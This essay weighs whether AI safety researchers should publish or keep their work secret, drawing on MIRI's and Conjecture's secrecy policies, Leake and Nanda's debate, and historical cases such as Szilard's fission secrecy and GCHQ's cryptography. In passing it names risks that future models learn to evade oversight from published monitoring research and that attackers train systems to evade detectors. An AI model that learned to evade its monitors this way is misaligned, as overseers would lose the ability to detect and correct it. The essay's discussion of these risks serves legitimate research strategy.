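Another researcher objected that the people to worry about are the few pioneers trying to invent a new kind of AI. They don't follow fashion, and they know which problems they need to solve. Someone building the first rocket would search the literature on heat-resistant tiles, however obscure, while everyone else read about faster trains. The objection persuaded Wentworth that obscurity protected his work less than he had thought. There is little technical writing on his subject, abstraction, so a pioneer looking for it could easily find his work.

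Obscurity also makes the paper less likely to be used to make AI safer, so p falls along with q. Wentworth answered that alignment researchers know what to look for and will find good work without wide publicity. That may be true of foundational theory, but tools that many engineers must adopt need to be well known.

His model depends on attention being scarce, so it is considerably weaker when an AI system can search every obscure paper for ideas relevant to a problem. Such a search would give an ordinary company some of the pioneer's advantage. The months of work needed to try out an idea are another barrier, but that barrier shrinks if AI does more of the engineering, as METR's findings about Anthropic suggest it might. Companies would still have difficulty knowing which ideas are correct, but one with enough computing power could test many of them.

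Better search tools help safety researchers find each other's neglected papers, so they raise the benefit of publishing as well as the harm. But a paper remains available after it is published, so its author needs to consider who will read it in several years. Future models might also learn how to evade oversight from published research on overseeing AI systems.

### Should safety researchers stop publishing?

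In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, called on her colleagues to stop publishing ideas and research about AI, with few exceptions. She argued that the outcome depends on whether alignment succeeds before capabilities do, that capabilities research has far more people and more money, and that almost no result helps only alignment. She added that alignment researchers are more likely to already have the insights they need, so publishing helps capabilities researchers more. She thought even a small contribution to capabilities was harmful, because the size of a result hardly matters if it pushes in the wrong direction.

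Leake conceded that secrecy would make alignment harder and that researchers had no good system for sharing work privately. One reply used simple numbers to argue that secrecy would do more harm than good. If capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one, even moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up that work by less than 10%. If ending publication slowed safety research by half, the field would lose far more than it gained. The argument assumes that safety researchers are about as good at advancing capabilities as everyone else, which Leake's supporters dispute by citing RLHF.

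Another reply was that ideas alone are worth little, because capabilities researchers have plenty of their own and ignore other people's until experiments show that they work. By this reasoning, a researcher should worry less about publishing a speculative idea than about publishing one with tests showing that it improves a large model.

In a comment on *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had already argued against this kind of caution for newcomers. The post urges authors to check whether their work might advance AI capabilities or increase s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale). It adapts Christiano's three factors to single papers, but admits that nobody can supply reliable numbers. It suggests that newcomers could do a rough check in a few minutes and then ask someone experienced.

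Nanda replied that people new to the field "wildly overthink the harms of publishing". He said the worry makes them anxious and more likely to give up, although a first project will probably have no effect on capabilities. Even asking for approval is a burden, and he said he would publish less himself if he had to run every post past a senior researcher. The post's author answered that publishing is irreversible. Another commenter pointed out that almost any internet comment is irreversible too, so irreversibility is an argument against publishing only if there is also a reason to expect large harm. The post's author later agreed with Nanda, saying he had been too new to judge which research was dangerous and that his caution had slowed his own progress.

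Leake and Nanda disagree most about whether the size of the harm matters. Nanda has the better argument for newcomers. A newcomer who stays silent loses feedback and may never become a useful researcher, which can easily outweigh a tiny chance of helping capabilities. Leake's rule would be sensible if silence had no downside, since even a tiny harm would then be worth avoiding. Nanda's argument doesn't justify publishing when an experienced researcher's result would immediately improve a frontier model, and a commenter who agreed with Nanda was most worried about people who had been in the field for years.

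### Publication and misuse

Criminals and hostile governments can use research that has no effect on how fast AI advances. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders:

| Factor | Favours attackers | Favours defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge without publication | Only defenders would have found it themselves | Attackers already have it and defenders don't |
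| Ability to use the work | The paper contains everything an attack needs | Only defenders have the skill and money to apply it |
| Effort on solutions | Publication brings in few new people | Publication brings in many |
| Possible solutions | No good defence exists | A small change removes the weakness |
| Spreading the solution | Many people must change their habits or equipment | One company can update everyone |

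Publishing safety research helps attackers of middling ability most, because the least capable can't use it and the most capable would discover it themselves. Releasing code mostly helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, while releasing a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one.

These factors explain why security researchers usually publish software flaws after warning the manufacturer. A programmer can often fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which no software update can fix. For example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice. Detecting AI-generated material offers limited help, because attackers can train their systems to evade the detector.

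Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They considered only security, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing for other reasons. They wrote in 2020 about AI research in general, and safety research includes more work aimed at defence, but their factors still apply to it. For example, a published way around a chatbot's safeguards does less lasting damage if the developer can change the model centrally than if thousands of people have already downloaded the model.

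Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore whether another team would soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This conflicts with the counterfactual adjustment in the last section. If every team publishes because another team would, the dangerous result comes out even when all of them would have preferred to withhold it. The adjustment correctly measures the effect of one researcher's decision, but it is a poor basis for a rule that many researchers will follow.

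### Safety research as a licence to deploy

Good safety research can also increase risk by making a dangerous system look acceptable. Companies have reasons to hold back a system that fails visibly or that might kill their own staff. But they would bear only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so they will tolerate more risk than everyone else would want. Research that reduces a system's risk to just below the level they tolerate may lead them to release it when they otherwise wouldn't have.

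Suppose, with invented figures, that a company will normally release a system only if it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Its new model has a 20% chance of causing one, which safety research cuts to 4%. The research removes 16 percentage points of risk if the company would have released the model anyway, but adds 4 points if the company would otherwise have withheld it. Overall risk stays the same if there was a 20% chance that the company would have released the model without the research, since 20% of 20% is 4%. If that chance was lower, the research does more harm than good, at least if no competitor releases something similar.

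The danger is greater if the company misjudges the remaining risk. If faults appear gradually, small failures give warning and each improvement makes the system somewhat safer. But if a system behaves well until it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, research that fixes the small failures removes the warnings and makes the product profitable. The worst case is that alignment is hard and executives believe they have solved it. A method could cause this harm without adding to capabilities, so the harm would not be included in Christiano's estimate or the threshold model.

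In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika responded to the objection that safety work creates false confidence. They argued that many companies had no credible safety effort, though they thought the field should guard against the problem in future. Hendrycks argued elsewhere that no other industry gives up on safety measures for fear of complacency. The 2022 argument was stronger when companies released nearly everything they built. Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models suggests that safety concerns now sometimes decide whether a model is released, so a reassuring result could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

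Keeping the research secret doesn't remove this risk. A researcher who gives her result privately to the company can prompt the same release, and outsiders then have less chance to point out that the result doesn't justify the release.

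## What does secrecy change about success, payoff and harm?

In the invented example, keeping research secret lowered its chance of success from 5% to 2% and its chance of harm from 10% to 1%, and left the payoff at 50 units. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Conjecture both chose secrecy and have explained their reasons and rules in detail. Their accounts suggest that all three quantities depend heavily on what the research is and who knows about it.

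### Does secrecy help researchers succeed?

In November 2018, MIRI made non-disclosure its default and planned to release a result mainly when it expected a specific safety benefit. At the time, AI researchers routinely posted their papers on a free public website. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to potentially dangerous research.

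MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what "alignment" and "optimisation" mean. Nate Soares, who led the institute and signed the announcement, compared its unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notes on electromagnetism, which ran to hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. Most scientists could safely wait for Maxwell's version. Soares thought that outsiders would gain just as little from MIRI's notes, and that writing for them would slow the research. He also found that people concentrate better when they aren't imagining how others will react, though he didn't consider this a major reason for secrecy by itself.

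A less familiar reason for secrecy was that it let people think more freely. MIRI's researchers knew that a theoretical insight might help capabilities in ways that would take five or ten years to become clear. Soares said many of them flinched from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet examined, and examining them took so much effort that most ideas fell into this group. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long and irritating process. The policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers before publishing.

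The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own reports, including Soares's. He didn't compare what they produced in open and closed settings, and people on a retreat also get away from email and meetings, which might explain some of the benefit. The benefit must also depend on how inhibited a researcher was to begin with. Neel Nanda thought newcomers greatly overestimated the harm of publishing, and a newcomer who believes him gets the same freedom without secrecy.

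MIRI also expected secrecy to make it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get feedback from scholars elsewhere, and raise money from donors who couldn't see its work. Outside researchers would get less help from its insights, and keeping secrets would take up staff time and strain relationships. Soares planned to offset some of the recruiting difficulties and wasn't very worried about helping outsiders less, but he expected the other drawbacks to have their full effect. He still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

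He added that these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier, and that it had become workable partly because money was less scarce. Someone still looking for a first grant can't count on easier funding. If donors fund anyone who claims to have important secrets, they will attract charlatans, but if they refuse to fund secret work, they encourage researchers to reveal dangerous results for money. A group can reduce this problem by letting an independent expert read its work, by demonstrating what a method does without explaining how it works, or by publishing harmless work of similar quality.

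Freer thinking improves the research, but success also requires someone to use the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open project has a 10% chance of finding a sound method and that developers have a 50% chance of adopting it, so the project has a 5% chance of success. Secrecy raises the chance of finding a sound method to 12% but cuts the chance of adoption to one in six, which lowers the chance of success to 2%. To match the open project, secrecy would have to triple the chance of finding a sound method, which seems far too much to expect from better brainstorming. But if the group has a reliable contact at the right company and the chance of adoption stays at 50%, the secret project has a 6% chance of success, slightly better than the open one.

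### Can an unpublished result reduce risk?

One objection to secret research is that a result nobody knows about can't help anyone. Soares accepted that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI, through a private handover or a later release. A private result might help the group with its own next project, but the findings from that project would also have to reach those people.

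AI companies' own researchers can meet it most easily. Tan (2026) suspects that the companies have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it is too closely tied to their training secrets. He offers this as a possible reason why Anthropic gave so little detail in a post about shaping the motivations of its Claude models. The evidence is thin, but the suspicion is plausible. If he is right, unpublished research may already be making some models safer, while competitors and outside researchers spend time rediscovering it. If five companies are equally likely to build the decisive system, a method that only one of them has brings a fifth of the expected benefit it would bring if all five used it.

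A group without such a contact can delay release until it understands the risks better. Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why the risks are hard to judge early. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for a calculation instead of a single answer. This makes the calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so MIRI would want to share an alignment result like interval arithmetic as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. An alignment result like probability theory might lead to more powerful AI, and its discoverers might not realise this for years.

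An invented example shows how waiting can help. Suppose a finding is equally likely to resemble interval arithmetic, in which case publishing it does 10 units of good, or probability theory, in which case publishing it does 14 units of harm. Publishing immediately then has an expected value of −2, and never publishing has a value of 0. If the group waits until it knows which kind it has, publishes only the harmless kind, and loses 40% of the benefit through the delay, the expected value is 3. Waiting helps only if the group learns more about the finding in the meantime. If it still can't tell after several years, it faces the same choice with less time left.

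MIRI acknowledged that delaying publication gives other people less time to build on the result and may lead them to waste effort discovering it themselves. If another team has a 20% chance each year of finding and publishing it, there is a 49% chance that the result will be public after three years even if the group keeps it secret. In that case, secrecy will have delayed both the harm and the benefit.

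Publishing a safety method is irreversible, but waiting to publish it can be too. If someone had designed a safer way for the programming language C to handle lists, but kept it private until most of the world's software depended on C, the idea would have come too late to prevent decades of insecure code. A safety method could lose its value in the same way if companies settle on a design for their models before hearing of it.

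How long to wait also depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive. Soares thought MIRI's ideas were less dangerous if powerful AI was close, because companies would have no time to turn abstract theory into new capabilities, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case. The acceleration that METR measured in 2026 makes long delays more harmful and strengthens the argument for releasing theoretical work, but not for releasing a technique that engineers could apply to their current models next month.

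A project can also become more open as it develops. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept and Kwa, 2023), he says his team worried that its chance of a big success was low, while sharing its ideas might carry a fixed 15% chance of greatly helping capabilities. If the chance of success were 3%, sharing would be better than doing nothing only if the payoff were more than five times the harm. Kwa admitted it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. He wanted the project to become less private once it had produced concrete research directions, partly to get feedback on them.

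### Conjecture's rules for keeping secrets

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) shows what a group has to do to keep its chance of harm low. The company expected some of its safety research to produce insights that would make AI more powerful. Every project therefore had one of three labels:

| Label | Who may know | How the label could be relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
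| Private | Members of named groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | – |

The coordinator, initially chief executive Connor Leahy, knew about every secret and private project. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator needed a good reason to refuse. Members could propose telling another person, but they had to inform everyone already on the list, and the coordinator could veto it. The company would fire anyone who leaked deliberately, even senior managers, but it promised to be lenient about mistakes so that staff would report them.

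The rules covered published work as well as new discoveries. Staff weren't supposed to reveal that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a published technique for training models faster, because this might draw attention to it.

Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each person keeps a secret with probability *r*, independently of the others, *n* people all keep it with probability *r*ⁿ. Thirty people who are each 99% reliable have a 74% chance of keeping it. At 95% reliability the chance falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. Five people who are each 95% reliable have a 77% chance. To limit the chance of a leak to 1% among thirty people, each would have to be about 99.97% reliable.

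Such caution slows work down. A commenter on the policy warned that outside advisers can take months to reply, and that a coordinator who alone knows every secret has nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. Every member has to agree before a secret project becomes private, so each new member also makes the project harder to open up.

Few organisations followed Conjecture's example. In *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy and that they knew of only one that had adopted one privately. They also decided to publish their non-hazardous work faster and with less polish to get more outside criticism.

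Company rules don't cover informal conversations between researchers who disagree about what is dangerous. Suppose one researcher tells another about an idea that she considers hazardous and he considers trivial. If everyone repeats whatever they think is harmless, truly dangerous ideas will get out too, because most people will have failed to recognise them. The alternative is that researchers stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them. One proposed rule is to keep quiet about anything a colleague considers dangerous, even if you disagree.

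The proposal lets you discuss a secret idea if you already knew it or later find it through your own research, so being told a secret makes you no more likely to spread it. Without this exception, a stranger could stop you from ever mentioning a common subject, such as birds, by declaring it hazardous. The exception is hard to apply honestly, though, because a hint can steer someone towards a discovery that feels like their own. A commenter suggested a time limit instead, so that if you would have found the idea within a week, you would keep it secret for a week.

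### What can still go wrong?

Leaks are the most obvious danger. Conjecture designed its secrecy policy to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to other rules. It warned staff about shared documents that preserve deleted text, and about confiding in romantic partners. It also recognised that secrecy can be lonely, and that a stressed or isolated employee is more likely to talk. Delaying release increases the chance of a leak because the secret must be kept for longer.

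A leak can do more harm than publication. If one reckless company obtains a stolen method, it can use the method immediately and keep its own improvements private. Safety researchers elsewhere won't know the method exists, so they can't work on defences. Publication would at least give them the method at the same time as the company.

A secret group can also cause harm through errors it doesn't detect, even if nothing leaks. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that the hardest errors to correct are those in which powerful people have invested their money or reputation. Scientists working openly settle such disputes in journals and at conferences, but he argued that in a secret project the side with more political strength tends to win. His argument may apply less to companies, which regularly develop good products in private, because their customers soon discover the faults. A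 private alignment method, however, might not get its first real test until it is used on the decisive system.

Secrecy within a group also makes errors harder to find. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists the risk that individual workers lose sight of the overall goal. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* favours a central organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside", so that good researchers can criticise each other's work. Such an organisation would catch more mistakes than isolated projects do, but more people could leak its work, and colleagues who share assumptions may all miss the same fault.

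If a researcher publishes everything except her work on one subject, competitors may guess that the subject is promising. Secrecy by default reduces this risk, because outsiders can't infer much from one unpublished project when nearly all projects are unpublished. Conjecture wanted staff to admit to having secrets when asked directly, but advised them to avoid implying that a hazardous project existed.

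Outsiders also can't tell whether a secretive group is working on something important, failing, or hiding its mistakes. Conjecture's coordinator decided whether a leak was deliberate, and another executive would judge the case if the coordinator was the suspect. Project members could see the decision process, but donors and the public could not. A secretive group's leaders may also have a personal interest in continuing a project that an independent reviewer would stop.

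Finally, insiders may use what they know to build a more powerful model, which a rule against sharing does not prevent. Commercial pressure makes this more tempting. By November 2022 Conjecture had begun developing products, although Leahy and colleagues said they were still committed to not building models beyond the state of the art for those products. Nothing suggests that they broke this promise, but when a group has valuable secrets and needs money, avoiding this harm depends heavily on such promises.

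### Publishing strategy but withholding details

A group can reduce some of these harms by discussing its strategy openly and withholding only dangerous technical details. The argument is that people trying to prevent catastrophes need to know about all the serious risks, whereas an attacker needs the details of only one, so public discussion of general risks helps defenders more than attackers. It also attracts funding and researchers from other fields. MIRI did something similar when it explained its goals, reasoning and even choice of programming language, but withheld its technical results.

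Strategy isn't always easy to separate from detail. Sometimes the general idea is the hard part, and a competent engineer can easily work out the rest. Conjecture's rule about published techniques is based on this worry, since just knowing that a serious company is interested in a method could persuade competitors to try it. When only a few people can fix a problem, telling them privately may achieve most of the benefit of public discussion with much less risk.

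Withholding details for a short time can also fail. Bozzini and Besençon describe how researchers announced in May 2018 that they had found critical flaws in email encryption, linked to advice for users, and promised the full details in two days. People began debating the flaws immediately, and the details leaked the next day, which forced the researchers to move faster than they had planned. The warning may still have protected some users.

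### When is the downside actually low?

The 1% chance of harm in the invented example can be realistic for one secret project and far too low for another. The figures below, also invented, keep the example's expected benefit of 1.0 and harm of 20 units. The total chance of harm is the sum of the chances from leaks, errors and misuse, which is accurate enough when they are small.

| | Four people studying how models hide their reasoning | Thirty people developing a faster training method |
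|---|---|---|
| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of a leak | 4% | 26% |
| Chance that a leak does serious harm | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of harm from a leak | 0.4% | 13% |
| Chance of harm from an undetected error | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of harm from misuse by insiders | 0.1% | 2% |
| Total chance of harm (q) | 1% | 15.5% |
| Expected value (V) | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Neither group publishes anything, and their members are equally reliable. The training method is more dangerous because more people know about it and it is more useful to a reckless developer. If only five people knew about it, the chance of a leak would fall to about 5%, the total chance of harm would also be about 5%, and V would rise to roughly zero. A group therefore can't assume that secret work has low downside risk, because the risk depends on the particular project and its safeguards.

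Publishing the training method might do even more harm, so a group that has already developed it may have no better choice than secrecy. A group that hasn't started would do better to choose a different project.

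## What happened when research was kept secret?

In 2018 MIRI predicted that secrecy would speed up its research overall. Two years later its leaders had given up on most of the research they were keeping secret. Secrecy may not have been the reason, and other secret research has turned out differently. Physicists tried in 1939 to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, and British codebreakers hid a new form of encryption for more than 20 years.

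### MIRI's undisclosed research

MIRI began the research in 2017. It hoped to find a way to build AI that would be easier to align than systems based on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections used to train nearly all current models. MIRI made this goal public but kept the technical results secret.

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Some researchers left, and others tried to rescue parts of it.

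Soares didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory, and he didn't mention secrecy. But he said the work had gone too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, and a lack of outside criticism could be one reason for that. A lack of money probably wasn't a reason. Soares had expected secrecy to cause trouble with donors, but MIRI received more than $6 million in 2020 without holding a formal fundraiser.

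The difficulty of alignment seems a better explanation than secrecy. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen from others, many of whom worked openly. But they judged everyone's work by their own standards, and the theory may have been wrong. Outsiders can't check because they haven't seen it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it failed. Another team could therefore spend years on the same failed approach.

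Thomas Kwa later concluded that his team at MIRI had been too afraid that sharing its work would spread its way of thinking to AI companies and speed up capabilities. Kwa said that, given his earlier confidence in the team's methods, he would have put that risk at 7% to 22.5%. He now puts it at 2.5% to 7.5%, though he calls all these numbers very rough. At the lower risk, and with a 3% chance of success, sharing would be better than doing nothing if the payoff was more than 0.8 to 2.5 times the harm, instead of five times.

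In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. One colleague disagreed and argued that research was still what MIRI did best. By December 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communication and a governance team drafting an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities (MIRI, 2025). It still supported a small amount of its own alignment research.

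MIRI's finances are now strong. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI also works much more openly now. The same announcement mentions six new papers by its governance team, all for a workshop at a machine-learning conference.

MIRI changed course because it had lost faith that anyone could solve alignment in the time available, openly or in secret, not because it had decided that secrecy was a mistake. The case is weak evidence against secrecy, but it doesn't support the hope that freer thinking greatly improves the chance of a discovery. We can also learn little from it about downside risk, since a project that largely failed may have had little worth stealing.

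### Szilard's attempt to silence nuclear physics

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, imagined a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone had discovered fission, and took out a secret British patent on it the next year. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) treats the patent as an attempt to control how people used the idea. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014) that Szilard mainly wanted to interest the British authorities, which he failed to do.

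When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on it secret. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he thought unlikely, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission, but didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

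The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi, who then asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers. Szilard's friends proposed a pact to other laboratories. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would wait to print them. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

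Weart found several reasons why Joliot-Curie refused to join the secrecy pact. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and he expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs. His group could lose credit and funding if others published first. As far as the French knew, the pact came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. The French doubted that everyone would keep to it, and they expected copies of the withheld papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, suggests a simpler explanation, that he refused because the *Physical Review* had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the pact.

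The French and Fermi both assumed that laboratories everywhere were trying to detect these neutrons, but according to Weart, only their two groups were doing this kind of experiment. Each group's decision therefore mattered far more than the group realised. Researchers can make the same mistake when they assume that somebody else will soon publish the same result.

Columbia then published too. Joliot-Curie's group later estimated that each fission releases 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either figure suggested that a chain reaction was possible. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study of Szilard by Katja Grace, in which she concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication led several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

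### What the later silence withheld

Physicists went on publishing fairly freely for about another year. In 1940, with Europe at war, they and the journals began to withhold nearly all important work on fission. The government gradually took over this voluntary system between 1939 and 1943. Some papers stayed secret for years. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted a paper about bombarding uranium in January 1941, but the *Physical Review* didn't print it until 1946. APS News (2024) identifies that paper as part of the discovery of element 94, now called plutonium.

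Some of this secrecy kept nothing from Germany. Between June 1939 and February 1940, researchers in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a nuclear reactor was possible with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Weart lists other unpublished discoveries from the spring of 1940 that were harder to make independently. American physicists found that carbon would work as a moderator and that a reactor could produce plutonium. Two physicists in Britain found a bomb's worth of the rare isotope uranium-235 could be separated.

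The best-known argument that secrecy hindered Germany rests on the carbon result. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how many neutrons German graphite (a dense form of carbon) absorbed, and decided that carbon was unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water, which was scarce. In the popular account, Bothe had made a mistake that Fermi's results could have corrected if Fermi had published them.

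*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this account, using modern data to correct the wartime measurements. The table gives absorption in millibarns, a unit for how readily an atom's nucleus captures a neutron. It also gives each graphite's impurities as the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons.

| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as boron (parts per million) |
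|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | – |
| Best American graphite (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Speer, another American graphite | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| German graphite (Siemens) | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Bothe's graphite was worse than any that Fermi considered. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while German manufacturers lost their American supply of petroleum coke in January 1940. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right to reject the graphite he had.

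Bothe was still wrong about why the graphite was unsuitable. He blamed the carbon itself, estimating that pure carbon absorbed 7.5 millibarns, more than twice the modern figure. Fermi's results would have pointed him to impurities. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the boron impurity several months later anyway, though Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. Even if Bothe had known, Germany would have needed better graphite. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer material in 1940, but Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of a heating process that removes other impurities but not boron.

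If they are right, withholding the carbon result probably did little to slow the German project. Grace similarly concludes that Szilard's secrecy as a whole probably slowed the project on average, but may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. No one had independently checked her conclusions when MIRI published them. The case for secrecy could be stronger in AI, because a frontier company already has the computing power to use a rival's method. Withholding a method from someone without that computing power would achieve much less.

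The silence was also a clue that secret research was under way. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing on fission, until then a very active subject. He wrote to Stalin to argue for a Soviet bomb project, citing the silence as evidence. Stalin may never have read the letter, and Soviet spies were already reporting on the Western programmes. But the American physicist Herbert York thought that the lack of American response to a Soviet discovery had helped convince the Russians that the United States had a large secret project. MIRI's policy of secrecy by default makes such a clue less likely, but Szilard's colleagues had already shown their interest in fission and couldn't hide it.

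### What Szilard achieved through politics

Szilard also tried to influence governments. In 1939 he drafted a letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German nuclear research. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* explains that Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the popular view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

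Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter. Roosevelt responded to it by setting up a small committee to fund experiments, and by about 1941 the Americans thought a bomb would probably be too difficult to build. British scientists had concluded the opposite and sent the Americans a report, but the committee's chairman didn't share it, which slowed down the side Szilard was trying to help. A British visitor came to find out what had happened to the report and persuaded Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, who took control of the research and sped it up.

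Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, ahead of his famous letter. The campaign failed in 1939, but it made physicists think seriously about security. It also created a system for reviewing papers, which Szilard hadn't planned and which later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. The physicists expected the secrecy to be temporary, but much of it became permanent.

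During the war, Szilard and James Franck, another physicist on the project, told policymakers that many countries would be able to build bombs because the underlying ideas couldn't stay secret. They called for international control of nuclear materials (CERN Courier). Szilard also petitioned against using the bomb on Japan. Bush, who had more influence, also warned President Truman against a secret arms race in September 1945. But support for international control collapsed as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. In 1962 Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World, which was still campaigning to reduce the nuclear threat in 2015 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard*, 2015).

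Szilard's later political work therefore achieved little of what he wanted during the years when it could have prevented an arms race. The Einstein letter is harder to judge, because it might have done more harm if it had had more influence. If it had led to the Manhattan Project, Szilard would have helped start the arms race he later opposed, to beat a German programme that never came close to a bomb. He couldn't have known that in 1939. His secrecy campaign had less potential for this kind of harm while it only delayed publication than it did once a government used the same system to build weapons.

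### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

With ordinary encryption, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. With public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on how hard it is to work out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others could overhear.

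GCHQ hid these discoveries from the public until December 1997, 24 years after Cocks made his. But the ideas stayed out of public view for only about three years. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same method as Cocks. None of them had seen GCHQ's work.

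GCHQ made little use of its discovery at first, partly because computers were slow. Once the methods were public, companies and programmers built them into the internet, and they now protect online banking, shopping and software updates. Publication also allowed outsiders to test the new systems. Shamir broke a competing system in 1982. The method he had helped discover survived years of attacks by mathematicians.

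GCHQ wanted to protect government messages, so the fact that nobody else used its method didn't make it a failure by GCHQ's own standards. GCHQ may also have wanted to keep strong encryption from the people it was spying on, and secrecy delayed their access to it by a few years. But a safety researcher who needs many companies to adopt her method would gain almost nothing from this kind of secrecy.

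### Why secret successes are hard to count

Before 1997, only a small official circle could have cited GCHQ as an example of successful secret research. Other discoveries may still be secret, while leaks and abandoned pacts attract attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 secret projects succeed and 60 fail. If the public eventually hears about a tenth of the successes and half of the failures, it will know of 4 successes and 30 failures, and will estimate the success rate at about 12% instead of 40%.

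The bias can also work the other way, because a group that fails quietly has little reason to tell anyone. MIRI was unusually frank when it announced that its main project had largely failed. With so few known cases, nobody can tell which bias is larger or calculate a reliable success rate.

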